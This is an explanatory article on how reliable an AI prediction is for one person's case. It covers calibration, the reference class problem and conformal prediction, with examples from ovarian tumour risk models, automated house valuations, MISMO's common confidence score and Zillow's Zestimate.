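# Telling people how reliable an AI prediction is for their own case

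## What it means to say how reliable one prediction is

Instance-level uncertainty is a statement of how reliable a model's output is for one case, rather than how accurate the model is on average. AI systems value houses, estimate medical risks, inform credit decisions and answer questions in chat windows, and some of them attach such a statement to each output, such as a percentage, a price range or the words "low confidence". The affected person is the one whose home, health, money or record the output concerns, whether or not they operate the system. Statisticians and computer scientists work on how to compute these statements, while psychologists and researchers in human–computer interaction study what people do with them.

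When doctors are planning surgery for a woman with an ovarian tumour, a model called ADNEX can estimate the probability that the tumour is malignant. Specialists often recommend advanced rather than conservative surgery when the estimate is 10% or higher. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) compared the model's estimates with the outcomes of 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer. At the 10% threshold, ADNEX correctly classified 79% of all the women as high or low risk.

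That 79% is of little help to the woman because it averages over two groups with different accuracy. Among the 316 women below the threshold, 296 had benign tumours, so a low-risk result was correct 94% of the time. Among the 578 above it, 414 had cancer, so a high-risk result was correct 72% of the time. The high-risk group is also mixed, including women with estimates of 11% and women with estimates of 95%. The woman wants a figure for her own tumour, and much of the theory concerns how close anyone can get to that.

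### Forms of the signal

A confidence score is a number or label attached to one output to show how likely it is to be right. Its meaning varies by system, and some scores only look like probabilities. Neural networks that choose among several answers usually produce softmax values, which are scores rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this rescaling does not ensure that the values match how often the answers are right. Readers also need to know whether a number refers to an event or to an answer, because they can easily mistake one for the other. For example, a 20% risk of cancer and 80% confidence in the answer "benign" carry the same information.

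A probability can be given in words instead of a number. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) quotes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's scale, on which "very likely" means a probability of at least 90% and "likely" means at least 66%. Without a published scale, readers have to decide for themselves what probability each term means.

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the true value with a stated frequency, for example a price range that contains the eventual sale price in nine valuations out of ten. A prediction set is the equivalent for categorical answers. Hullman and colleagues illustrate it with a patient's photograph of a rash. The most probable diagnosis is pityriasis rosea, which clears up by itself, but the set also contains Lyme disease and a skin lymphoma. An interval can also surround a probability, as in "26%, between 20% and 32%", though statisticians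 dispute what such a range means for one person. A system can also abstain, giving no answer and leaving the case to a human.

### Calibration, discrimination and coverage

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and observed frequency. A system is calibrated if, for every confidence level p that it uses,

P(correct | stated confidence = p) = p.

If a system is calibrated, about 80% of the outputs it marks 80% are correct. For risk scores, this means that about 80% of the people given a score of 80% have the outcome. Systems that choose among many answers are often calibrated only for the answer they rank highest, a property called top-label calibration. The smaller probabilities may then be wrong, including the 5% for lymphoma that a patient may be most worried about.

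A model can be perfectly calibrated and still give scores that are useless for deciding which answers to check. This happens if a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 700 right and attaches 70% to every answer. Suppose another model also gets 700 right, but attaches 90% to 600 answers, of which 540 are right, and 40% to the other 400, of which 160 are right. This model is perfectly calibrated too, but a person who sees 40% has a reason to check that answer elsewhere.

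The two models differ in discrimination, which is how well a confidence signal separates right outputs from wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The model with a constant 70% gets 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. The model with two confidence levels gets 0.79, and a perfect signal would get 1.

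ADNEX shows that a model can discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. Its estimates ranked the women well, with an AUROC of 0.91 for telling malignant tumours from benign ones, but were too low overall, adding up to about 353 cancers when 434 occurred. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged but put every woman below the threshold for advanced surgery.

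For intervals and sets, the counterpart of calibration is coverage, the share of cases in which the interval or set contains the true answer. Marginal coverage is the share across all cases, while conditional coverage is the share among cases of a given kind. Suppose a valuation tool's price ranges have 90% marginal coverage on 1,000 homes, of which 900 are ordinary flats and 100 are unusual houses. The ranges could contain the true value for 846 of the flats (94%) but only 54 of the houses (54%). Ranges could also reach 90% coverage by being too wide to be useful, so coverage has to be read together with width. Conformal prediction, a method that uses a model's past errors to build intervals or sets, guarantees marginal coverage, but Hullman and colleagues cite applied papers that mistakenly call the result "personalized".

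### The reference class problem

A tumour is malignant or benign, and an answer is right or wrong, so "80% reliable" describes a group of cases that a person or an algorithm has treated as similar. The actual rate can vary widely within that group. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated cancer model that assigns some people a probability of 0.6. Sixty per cent of them do have cancer, but they could be made up of two equal subgroups, one in which everyone has cancer and one in which only 20% do. The score would then be correct for the whole group but far off for both halves. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this error grouping loss, and they detected it in existing image and language networks, notably when the data differed from the networks' training data.

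Dawid gives the example of Sam, whose life insurer wants to know his risk of dying in the next 12 months. The insurer can look up how many people of Sam's age and sex died within a year. It can narrow the group to people who also smoke, drink and exercise as Sam does, and get another number. Each added characteristic makes the group more like Sam but smaller, until only Sam is left and there is no frequency to compute. This is the reference class problem. One case belongs to many groups, the groups give different probabilities, and the data do not determine which group is the right one for that case.

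A case can also belong to two groups, neither of which contains the other. To estimate the risk that a student, Karl, will fail his statistics examination, one could use Karl's failure rate in his other examinations, perhaps 10%, or the failure rate of other students in statistics, perhaps 40%. Dawid regards both estimates as defensible. They differ because they use different information, and neither uses all of it.

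Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, reviews evidence that valid medical prediction methods can give the same patient very different risks. Dawid discusses the actress Angelina Jolie, who wrote in 2013 that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. The figure seems to come from the website of a genetic testing company, which gave risks of "up to 87%" for people with a mutation in either of two genes, which would mean that the upper limit for a large group was given as her own risk.

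Developers can calibrate a model separately for more and more groups, which helps but does not solve the problem. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that any imperfect predictor is miscalibrated within the group of people on whom it errs, so only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every group to which a person belongs. Van Calster and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in medical statistics. They distinguish four levels of calibration and call the strictest, which requires predicted risks to match observed rates for every combination of patient characteristics, "practically unachievable".

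*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem", because one can choose a prediction method that promises calibration on the sets of cases one cares about. This answer is reasonable for an insurer or a hospital, which can choose those sets, but less satisfying for Sam, who does not choose them and may never learn what they were.

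Dawid's own proposal starts from the individual. A forecaster states a probability for each case, using whatever information is available, and the forecasts are then tested in bulk. A weather forecaster who always announces 50%, in a place where it rains every second day, passes a test over all days but fails one on odd-numbered days alone. Forecasts that pass on every subset that can be picked out using the available information are as good as that information allows. Dawid shows that any two forecasters who achieve this with the same information must agree in the limit, as cases accumulate. But agreement in the limit doesn't determine the probability for any single person, and no general method can guarantee forecasts this good. The probabilities also change when more information is available. Dawid would keep the phrase "individual risk", provided that whoever uses it explains what they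 mean.

A person who receives an "80%" can sensibly ask which cases the 80% refers to and what information about their own case went into it.

### Uncertainty that more information could remove

Uncertainty in a prediction can be epistemic, which comes from what the predictor has not learned, or aleatoric, which comes from variation in outcomes that the available data cannot explain. *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) introduces these terms with a buyer who asks an aunt, an estate agent in the countryside, to value a luxury home in the city. She gives a wide range. The uncertainty is epistemic if the range is wide because she has little experience of such homes, and aleatoric if it is wide because similar city homes sell at very different prices. If a model makes the valuation instead, more examples of similar homes reduce its epistemic uncertainty but not the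 aleatoric uncertainty. A new variable, such as the condition of the kitchen, may reduce aleatoric uncertainty, and a homeowner can provide that information even though they cannot supply a thousand more sales.

The distinction can take a mathematical form. Perez-Lebel and colleagues split a model's expected error into three parts:

expected error = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss.

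Calibration loss and grouping loss are epistemic because together they measure how far the model falls short of the best possible one. Irreducible loss is aleatoric. In the example of the people with a score of 0.6, the squared error consists of a calibration loss of 0, a grouping loss of 0.16 and an irreducible loss of 0.08. Two thirds of the error is therefore epistemic, and an ordinary calibration check would not detect this part.

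In real systems, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can rarely be separated this cleanly, because nobody knows the true probabilities. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, reports that measures of aleatoric uncertainty detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as measures built for epistemic uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the two words for more than two things. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty that is not aleatoric remains however much of the usual data is collected, though a single observation of a different kind would remove it. The most practical position for a layperson is that of *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026), which treats uncertainty as reducible only with respect to a stated resource. On a screen, "A surveyor's visit would probably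 narrow this range" is more useful than "Epistemic uncertainty: high".

### Taking advice and being subject to a decision

What a person can do with such information depends on who makes the decision. A homeowner can ignore an automatic valuation, but a loan applicant cannot ignore the score on which a bank bases its refusal. Patients are often in between, because the doctor receives the model's advice but the patient can usually decline the treatment.

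| Response to an uncertain output | Person who may reject the advice | Person about whom someone else decides |
|---|---|---|
| Check | Compare the output with other evidence | Look for errors in the data behind the decision |
| Wait | Postpone the sale or the treatment | Ask the decision-maker to hold off |
| Seek a second opinion | Consult a surveyor, a doctor or another tool | Request a review by a human |
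| Supply data | Add missing facts to the estimate | Send corrections and new evidence for the decision-maker to weigh |
| Contest | Seldom necessary: disregard the output | Argue that the decision is wrong and ask for its reversal |

The table does not show that the person receiving a prediction may know something relevant that the model didn't. A calibrated probability is calibrated only with respect to the information the model had. Hullman and colleagues show that someone who knows more, such as a doctor who has talked to the patient, can make a worse decision by deferring to the probability than by combining it with that knowledge.

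People subject to decisions need evidence that will persuade someone else. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, identify three kinds: wrong data about the person, relevant facts that the model left out, and disagreement among equally good models. The third kind also measures how uncertain a prediction is for an individual case. Suppose a bank could have trained ten equally accurate models, and six would reject an applicant while four would approve. If the applicant's data warrant rejection, four of the models are wrong, and if they warrant approval, six are. Either way, a model picked at random from the ten had at least a 40% chance of being wrong about this applicant. An applicant who knew that would have a serious argument for having the decision reviewed, and Freiesleben and colleagues contend that European data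 protection law arguably already gives a right to such information.

Experiments have mostly studied people who take advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of appropriate reliance, which means following an output when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. In every definition it covers, the participant receives advice and makes the final decision. Twenty of the studies used laypeople or crowd workers, often on tasks in which they had no stake, so most participants took advice on decisions that did not affect them. Much less is known about what people need when the prediction is about them. In *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024), 24 job seekers and retirees questioned a researcher about an employment-prediction algorithm or a health-monitoring wristband. Those who saw high risks in the system wanted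 to know why an institution would deploy it, which a confidence score does not explain.

### Three tests

Three separate questions apply to any signal of how reliable one prediction is: whether it is accurate, whether the person understands it, and whether it helps them decide better.

Accuracy means calibration, discrimination and coverage, preferably for cases like the person's own. People can misunderstand even familiar numbers. Dawid recounts a survey in which Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. Some thought that three in ten meteorologists expected rain, and others thought the figure described the amount of rain. Meteorologists mean that it rains the next day in three out of ten cases when conditions are like today's, so the misunderstanding was largely about the reference class.

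Accuracy does not automatically lead to better decisions. With ADNEX, using a 10% threshold for advanced surgery implies that nine unnecessary advanced operations are as bad as giving one cancer patient the lesser operation. Compared with advanced surgery for all 894 women, following the model would have spared 296 women an unnecessary advanced operation and given 20 women with cancer the lesser one. At nine to one, avoiding 296 unnecessary operations is as good as preventing about 33 cancer patients from getting the lesser operation. Subtracting the 20 who would have gotten it leaves a net benefit equivalent to 13 cancer patients among the 894 women. This benefit is real but smaller than a patient might expect from an AUROC of 0.91.

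Experiments with people give further reason for caution. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises two studies. In one, displaying the AI's confidence failed to improve decisions because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. In the other, hedged wording made people accept fewer answers but did not make them more accurate. Raees and Papangelis list displaying uncertainty among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance, but they base this on a single study.

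Hullman and colleagues warn against judging one decision by how it turned out. A doctor who treats a suspicious mole as melanoma, because that is the most likely diagnosis, has decided well even if it proves to be psoriasis. Researchers applying this third test therefore have to look at many decisions and weigh how much harm different errors do. A person subject to someone else's decision does not make the decision, so for them the test is whether the signal helps to get wrong decisions reversed while right ones stand.

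## House valuations: forecast standard deviations and confidence scores

Automated valuation models (AVMs) are computer programs that estimate a property's market value from data such as earlier sales, tax records and floor area. Mortgage lenders use them to check that a home is worth enough to secure a loan, and property websites show their estimates to anyone who looks up an address. AVMs sold to lenders usually include a measure of reliability with each valuation.

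The most established measure is the forecast standard deviation (FSD), an AVM's estimate of the typical percentage error of one valuation. *Metrics Matter*, a 2005 article by Gordon for mortgage lenders, defines it as the expected standard deviation of the eventual sale price around the valuation, expressed as a proportion. A proportion is more convenient than a dollar amount because lenders can use it to compare a $100,000 house with a $300,000 one. Gordon worked for Freddie Mac, which buys mortgages from lenders and has its own AVM.

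### How past errors become a range

To estimate an FSD, a vendor can run its AVM on homes whose sale prices it knows and record the error for each:

error = (sale price − valuation) / valuation.

Suppose five similar homes sold for 15% below the valuation, 5% below it, exactly the valuation, 5% above it and 15% above it. The average error is zero. The squared errors are 225, 25, 0, 25 and 225, which average 100, and the square root of 100 is 10. The vendor would give the next similar home an FSD of 10%, although in practice it would want far more than five sales.

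Vendors differ in how they decide which homes are similar. Meridian's *Forecast Standard Deviation (FSD) Explained* describes how a British vendor computes a raw confidence score from 49 features of the property and its location, such as the number of recent sales nearby. The vendor then groups homes by that score, property type and price band, and gives each home the standard deviation of its group's past errors. It calibrated the groups against 147,239 sales. The American vendor Clear Capital has a second model predict the error of each valuation, according to its *When to use AVMs and appraisals in property valuation*. That model also has to learn from the errors on other homes, though its predictions may seem more individual, so the reference class problem remains. If the data don't record that a house has a leaking roof, the house gets the FSD of similar homes with sound roofs.

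A valuation of $400,000 with an FSD of 10% gives a range from $360,000 to $440,000. If the errors follow a normal curve centred on zero, about 68% of such homes sell within their range. Gordon multiplies the FSD by 1.65 to get a range that contains 90% of sale prices, which here is $334,000 to $466,000.

Both conditions matter. If homes sell for 5% less than their valuations on average, and the errors have a standard deviation of 10% around that average, only about 62% of sale prices are within 10% of the valuation. A normal curve also assigns a low probability to very large errors, which can occur when, for example, public records omit an extension. Conformal prediction can build price ranges without assuming a normal curve, but the FSD is the usual starting point in American mortgage lending. Clear Capital's *FSD (forecast standard deviation)* reports that most AVM confidence scores are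 derived from the FSD.

### Scores that look like probabilities

The simplest way to turn a forecast standard deviation (FSD) into a confidence score is to subtract it from 100%. A help page from the vendor HouseCanary, *When generating an automated valuation for a property, how are Confidence Scores*, gives the example of a property with an FSD of 12% and a confidence score of 88%. *Automated Valuation Models*, a 2025 brochure from another vendor, ICE, uses the same rule.

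A confidence score of 88% means that the sale price has about a 68% chance of being within 12% of the valuation. A homeowner could easily read it as an 88% chance that the valuation is right. If errors are normally distributed, the range with an 88% chance of containing the sale price is about 19% either side of the valuation. For a score of 95%, the matching range is about 10% either side, and for a score of 80% it is about 26%. Because the range changes with the score, the score isn't the probability of any one event, and nobody can check its calibration without first converting it back into an FSD.

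HouseCanary describes confidence scores above 85% as high, scores from 70% to 85% as medium and anything lower as low. Freddie Mac's AVM used stricter bands in 2005, counting an FSD of up to 13% as high confidence, 13% to 20% as medium and more than 20% as low. An FSD of 25% would be labeled medium under HouseCanary's bands but low under Freddie Mac's. For a home valued at $400,000, that FSD gives a 68% range of $300,000 to $500,000.

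Even vendors can mix up the two scales. ICE's brochure lists eight AVMs, and for seven of them the FSDs start at 5% or less. For the eighth, ValueSure, it lists FSDs of 75% to 96% and confidence scores of 25 to 4. Someone has probably swapped the columns, because FSDs that high would make ValueSure very inaccurate, and ICE advertises its accuracy.

### The Common Confidence Score

Lenders that buy valuations from several vendors have to compare scores that don't mean the same thing. Dohnert (2025), in *MISMO Launches Confidence Score Standard for AVMs*, gives the example of three vendors that rate the same property "92", "B" and "High". Gordon complained about the same mix of letters and numbers twenty years earlier.

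MISMO, the American mortgage industry's standards organisation, set out to replace these scores with a single one. Its panel of industry experts met 40 times in about a year. MISMO (2025) released the AVM Common Confidence Score on 21 August, after public comment. MISMO (2026) announced on 21 April that the score had reached recommendation status, the final step for its standards. Six vendors had implemented it by then: Clear Capital, Consolidated Analytics, Cotality, ICE, Quantarium and Veros.

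The confidence score is the probability that a valuation is within 10% of the property's market value. A score of 85% means an 85% chance of being that close (Chrisman Commentary, *Turning Confidence into Clarity*, 2026). The 10% threshold comes from a test the industry already used for automated valuation models, which measures the share of valuations within 10% of a benchmark such as the sale price. MISMO's Jonathan Kearns told Dohnert that the forecast standard deviation had not been widely adopted because it was complex.

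If errors are normal and centred on zero, the common score follows from the FSD:

common score = 2Φ(10% / FSD) − 1,

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. With an FSD of 20%, the permitted error of 10% is half a standard deviation. Φ(0.5) is about 0.69, so the score is about 38%. The table applies both rules to a valuation of $400,000.

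| FSD | Range with about 68% coverage | One minus FSD | HouseCanary's label | Common score under normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $380,000 to $420,000 | 95% | High | 95% |
| 10% | $360,000 to $440,000 | 90% | High | 68% |
| 12% | $352,000 to $448,000 | 88% | High | 60% |
| 20% | $320,000 to $480,000 | 80% | Medium | 38% |
| 30% | $280,000 to $520,000 | 70% | Medium | 26% |

The two scales agree at an FSD of 5% and diverge quickly as the FSD rises. At the bottom of HouseCanary's "high confidence" band, just under an FSD of 15%, a valuation has only about an even chance of being within 10%. A score of 85% on the common scale requires an FSD of about 7%. A valuation whose score falls from 90% to 68% because the vendor changed scales is exactly as reliable as before, but people used to the subtraction rule may take the lower score as bad news.

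The common scale makes differences in risk easier to see. Suppose a lender has lent $320,000 against a home valued at $400,000. The sale price would fail to cover the loan if it were more than 20% below the valuation. If valuation errors are normally distributed, the probability of that is about 2% with an FSD of 10% and about 16% with an FSD of 20%. For this sevenfold increase in risk, the confidence score falls from 90% to 80% under the subtraction rule and from 68% to 38% on the common scale.

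But the common score doesn't distinguish valuations that are too high from those that are too low. A lender mostly fears valuations that are too high, while a homeowner setting an asking price may fear one that is too low. The score also doesn't measure the size of the errors. Two homes can both have a score of 68% when one valuation is likely to be off by 12% and the other by 40%. For someone planning a sale or purchase, a price range in dollars is more useful, provided its coverage is stated.

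The new standard doesn't improve the valuations themselves. The Appraisal Institute's *MISMO’s AVM Confidence Score + Upcoming Rent Control Webinar* (2026), a newsletter for professional valuers, notes that vendors still use their own mathematics and data, and that their accuracy still differs. AVMs remain less reliable in rural areas, in neighbourhoods where few homes change hands, and for homes with an unusual design or a lot of land. The newsletter advises treating a low score as a reason to look more closely rather than as evidence that the value is wrong, which is sound because a valuation with a score of 38% may still be very close.

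An 80% score from one vendor means the same as an 80% score from another only if both vendors' scores are calibrated. Veros, which still reports its own older score alongside the common one, tells users to check that a vendor's scores meet the definition before relying on them.

### Testing the numbers against sales

Gordon describes how a lender can test the FSD. The lender collects sales that are still in progress or too recent to appear in public records, such as those behind loans that closed in the past 30 days, so that the AVM can't have already used their prices. For each home, the lender checks whether the sale price is within one FSD of the valuation. Because each range is based on the home's own FSD, a single test can combine homes with different FSDs. At least 68% of the prices should fall within one FSD, about 80% within 1.28 FSDs, and about 90% within 1.65 FSDs.

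Suppose a lender tests 1,000 sales and finds that 610 prices fall within one FSD of the vendor's estimates. If the errors are normally distributed, 61% of them fall within 0.86 standard deviations, so the true standard deviations are about 16% larger than the vendor's FSDs. An FSD of 10% should have been nearly 12%.

Gordon's test is too lenient because it sets only a minimum for the share of prices that fall inside the ranges. A vendor could pass by exaggerating every FSD, so a lender should also complain if 85% of prices fall inside. The test for confidence labels has a similar weakness. Gordon suggests pooling all the high-confidence valuations, which have FSDs of up to 13%, and checking that at least 68% of them are within 13% of the price. If most of those homes have FSDs of around 8%, about 90% of the valuations should be that close, so a result of 70% would pass despite revealing a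 serious problem.

Since good marginal coverage can hide poor coverage for unusual homes, the lender should also count groups such as rural homes separately.

The common score is easier to test. The lender takes all valuations with scores around 80% and checks whether about 80% of them are within 10% of the sale price. The sale price stands in for market value, although a seller in a hurry may accept less than the home is worth. Appraisals, which are valuations by licensed professionals, are another possible benchmark, but Gordon warns that FSDs match them less closely than they match sale prices.

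All of these tests use homes that have sold. That is a problem for owners who want to refinance, because their homes are usually not on the market. An AVM that uses asking prices may do well on listed homes and much worse on unlisted ones.

No public audit seems to have checked whether FSDs or common scores stay reliable across prices, areas or neighbourhoods. Kennedy, the head of the AVM testing company AVMetrics, recommended more testing, including an "FSD Analysis", in reply to questions that the Federal Housing Finance Agency put to the industry in December 2020. Published figures by area cover only the valuations themselves, so they cannot show whether the FSDs or scores are reliable. A neighbourhood with larger valuation errors can still have good FSDs if the FSDs there are larger too.

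### What reaches the homeowner

Regulation B, a US federal lending rule, requires a lender to give an applicant a copy of every written valuation it develops for a loan secured by a first mortgage on a home. *§ 1002.14 Rules on providing appraisals and other valuations*, which includes official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, states that AVM reports count. The lender must send the copy promptly once the valuation is complete, and no later than three business days before the loan closes, though applicants can waive this deadline. It must provide the copy free of charge, even to applicants it turns down. In one of the commentary's examples, a lender breaks the rule by holding an AVM report it received on day 5 until an appraisal is ready on day 35.

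Applicants for a home-equity loan that ranks behind an existing mortgage have no right to a copy under this section, because the loan isn't secured by a first lien. Home-equity lending is where Gordon saw lenders using AVMs in 2005. The section doesn't mention confidence scores or FSDs, but it does cover attachments that are an integrated part of a valuation. Veros includes the common score in its AVM report, so some applicants should receive a score along with the value. The lender doesn't have to explain the score, though, and Chrisman Commentary describes the common score as "Not consumer-facing".

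An applicant who does get an FSD could use it when a loan is refused. Suppose a lender will lend at most 80% of a home's value, and refuses a $320,000 loan because the AVM values the home at $380,000. The home would need to be worth $400,000, about 5% more than the valuation. If the FSD is 10% and errors are normally distributed, there is about a 30% chance that the home would sell for at least that much. The applicant can't overrule the lender, but this is a good reason to ask for an appraisal.

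*Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (Federal Register, 2024) sets out a second federal rule, on the quality of AVMs, which six agencies adopted with effect from 1 October 2025. Lenders, and companies that turn mortgages into securities, must have policies and controls designed to ensure a high level of confidence in AVM estimates, protect against manipulated data, avoid conflicts of interest, test random samples and comply with discrimination law. The rule applies, for example, when they use an AVM to decide on a mortgage on someone's main home, but not when they use one to monitor existing loans. In this rule, "confidence" is a goal for the company's controls rather than a number for each home.

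The agencies let lenders design those controls to suit their size and risks. Some commenters wanted the rule to bind AVM developers, because lenders have no control over how the models work, and several asked for an independent body to test AVMs. The agencies replied that testing bodies could be helpful and that lenders were free to work with them. A homeowner therefore relies on the testing the lender chooses to do, and gets no direct information about how reliable the valuation is.

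Far more people see a Zestimate, the valuation that the property website Zillow publishes for more than 110 million American homes. Each comes with an estimated sales range, which Zillow's *What is a Zestimate?* describes as the prices the home "could reasonably sell for". The page doesn't state how often homes sell within their range, so owners can't tell whether one in three sells outside it or one in twenty. Zillow also withholds the Zestimate for some homes, including those whose estimates are too uncertain, so a missing figure can signal low confidence.

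An owner can use the width of the range to compare the reliability of estimates for different homes, even without knowing how often the range contains the sale price. Zillow's *5 Helpful Tips for Talking With Clients About the Zestimate* tells estate agents that a narrower range means a more accurate estimate. An older Zillow blog post, *Home IN the Range*, compares two homes in Washington State with nearly the same Zestimate. The range was almost $150,000 wider for the home on Whidbey Island than for the one in Seattle. At the time, 62% of Zestimates in the island's county were within 10% of the sale price, compared with 73% in Seattle's county.

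Zillow does publish national error rates. *How Accurate Is a Zestimate?*, by Firks, an estate agent in Illinois, reports that on 8 August 2026 the median error was 1.78% for homes on the market and 7.20% for all others, with half the errors in each group larger than the median. Firks explains that the figure for listed homes is lower because Zillow measures it with the last Zestimate before a sale is agreed, which already takes the asking price into account. For people still deciding whether to sell, the relevant figure is 7.20%, or $28,800 on a $400,000 home.

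The median doesn't show how large some of the errors are. Tacher's *What's the Most Accurate Home Value Website?* gives Zillow's figures for unlisted homes in May 2026, when the median error was also 7.20%. About 62% of Zestimates were within 10% of the sale price and 83% were within 20%, so 17% missed by more than 20%. If the errors for all these homes followed a single normal distribution with that median error, only about 6% would have missed by that much. One explanation is that typical errors vary a lot from home to home. In the Pittsburgh area, for example, the median error for unlisted homes was 11.21%. National error rates therefore can't replace a range for the individual home. Zillow provides such a range but unfortunately doesn't explain how to read it.

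Homeowners can also correct some errors themselves. Zillow lets them update facts about their home, such as the number of bedrooms, and advises them to report improvements to the local tax assessor, because the model doesn't account for unreported remodelling.

### How sellers and buyers respond to the Zestimate

People act on these valuations. Fu, Jin and Liu (2022) followed about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh from March 2019 to March 2021, collecting data from Zillow's pages roughly every two weeks (*Does Human-Algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, National Bureau of Economic Research working paper). Their main sample was about 38,000 homes that came up for sale.

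Simply comparing Zestimates with asking prices would not show much about whether one affects the other, since a new kitchen may raise both. Fu and colleagues instead used three changes that Zillow made to its algorithm in 2019. Each change shifted the Zestimates of most homes at once, although the homes themselves had not changed. The researchers calculated how much of the shift depended on recorded features such as size and age, and measured how asking prices responded to that part. The method assumes that sellers and buyers did not change how they valued those features at the same times and in the same way.

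A Zestimate that was 1% higher before listing raised the asking price by 0.733%. The effect was 0.579% among homes listed within about a month of an algorithm change, where the assumption is safest. At the 0.733% rate, a Zestimate that is 10% too high would raise the asking price of a home that should be listed at $400,000 by about $29,000.

Buyers responded much less. For a given asking price, a 1% higher Zestimate raised the sale price by 0.081%. This result comes from only 1,059 sales in Boston and Pittsburgh, and it became smaller and less statistically significant when Fu and colleagues left out the June algorithm change. It also excludes any effect the Zestimate has on the sale price through the asking price, so the total effect could be larger. The estimated effects on the chance of a sale and the time to sell were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

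Zillow feeds asking and sale prices back into its model, so an error could in principle perpetuate itself. In a simulation that used these estimates, Fu and colleagues raised all Zestimates by 20% on average, and prices returned to normal after about 60 weeks. This is reassuring about the market, but it doesn't help people who bought or sold during those weeks.

INFORMS's *New Research Finds Zillow’s Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* (2025) announced a study of 4,027 homes in 140 Pittsburgh neighbourhoods, by a team that again included Runshan Fu. The team built a mathematical model of how people list, price and buy homes. They used it to estimate that, on average, the Zestimate increased sellers' profits by 4.36% and buyers' surplus, the value that buyers get beyond what they pay, by 5.94%. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, because nobody observed the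 same market without Zestimates.

Zestimates were less accurate in poorer neighbourhoods, yet sellers there gained more, 4.78% compared with 4.21% in richer ones. The researchers say this is because people there were more uncertain about values to begin with, so even a rough estimate helped them. Buyers there also gained more, 9.09% compared with 7.26%, although INFORMS doesn't explain why both buyer figures are above the overall average of 5.94%.

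The averages include people who did not gain. When the Zestimate was too low, only 44% of homes sold for a higher profit than they would have without it. NYU Stern, Fu's business school, notes in its summary of the study that overestimates can delay a sale and underestimates can lower the price. Sellers harmed in these ways would have benefited most from knowing that the estimate for their own home was unreliable.

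Zillow's range is meant to show sellers and buyers how reliable the Zestimate is for a particular house, but there appears to be no published test of whether they use it, or whether a confidence score would change what they do. Fu and colleagues describe the range as a kind of confidence interval, but they estimate the effects of the Zestimate itself. The little evidence available comes from the Zillow blog post about Whidbey Island. Its author looked into complaints from sellers whose Zestimate was below their asking price, and found that the asking price was usually still within the range. Many of these sellers had seen the estimate on the map and gone straight to the feedback form, without opening the page that showed the range.

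## Price ranges for flats in Oslo: how conformal prediction works and what it guarantees

Conformal prediction can give price ranges with known coverage even if valuation errors don't follow the normal curve that the FSD relies on. Researchers have tried 16 versions of it on flats in Oslo. All of them met the overall coverage target, but coverage varied between parts of the city.

### A range from 19 past sales

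Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a widely used version called split conformal prediction. For house prices it has four steps:

1. Divide the past sales into two parts at random, and train the valuation model on the first part.
2. Use the model to value the homes in the second part, the calibration set. Give each home a score for how wrong the model was, such as the percentage by which the sale price differed from the valuation.
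3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here 1 − α is the desired coverage, and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new home, extend the range by that amount above and below the model's valuation.

Suppose the calibration set has 19 flats, and the model missed their sale prices by these percentages, ignoring direction:

0.4, 1.1, 1.9, 2.6, 3.3, 4.0, 4.8, 5.5, 6.3, 7.1, 8.0, 8.8, 9.7, 10.9, 12.2, 13.1, 14.5, 16.0, 31.0

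For 90% coverage, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest error is 16.0%. If the model values a new flat at 4 million Norwegian kroner (NOK), the range is NOK 3.36 million to NOK 4.64 million.

For 95% coverage, k is 19, so the one very bad valuation sets the width and the range grows to 31% either side. For 99%, k is 20, but there are only 19 errors, so the method gives an infinitely wide range. A finite range needs at least nine past errors for 90% coverage and at least 99 for 99% coverage.

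### The guarantee and its proof

Split conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage:

P(the new home's price is in its range) ≥ 1 − α.

This holds for any model and any pattern of errors, provided that the 19 calibration homes and the new home are exchangeable, meaning that the 20 sales were equally likely to arrive in any order. Homes drawn at random from the same population meet this condition. It fails if, for example, the calibration sales come from a calm market and the new sale comes from a boom.

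The proof only requires counting. Once the new flat sells, there are 20 errors instead of 19. If the flats are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the 18 smallest. When it is, it is no larger than the 18th smallest of the 19 old errors, and the sale price is in the range. The range therefore has a 90% chance of containing the sale price. With other sample sizes, the rounding in step 3 can make coverage slightly higher than the target, but never lower.

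This argument holds however good or bad the model is. A poor model makes large errors, so its ranges are wide, but they contain the price as often as a good model's narrow ones.

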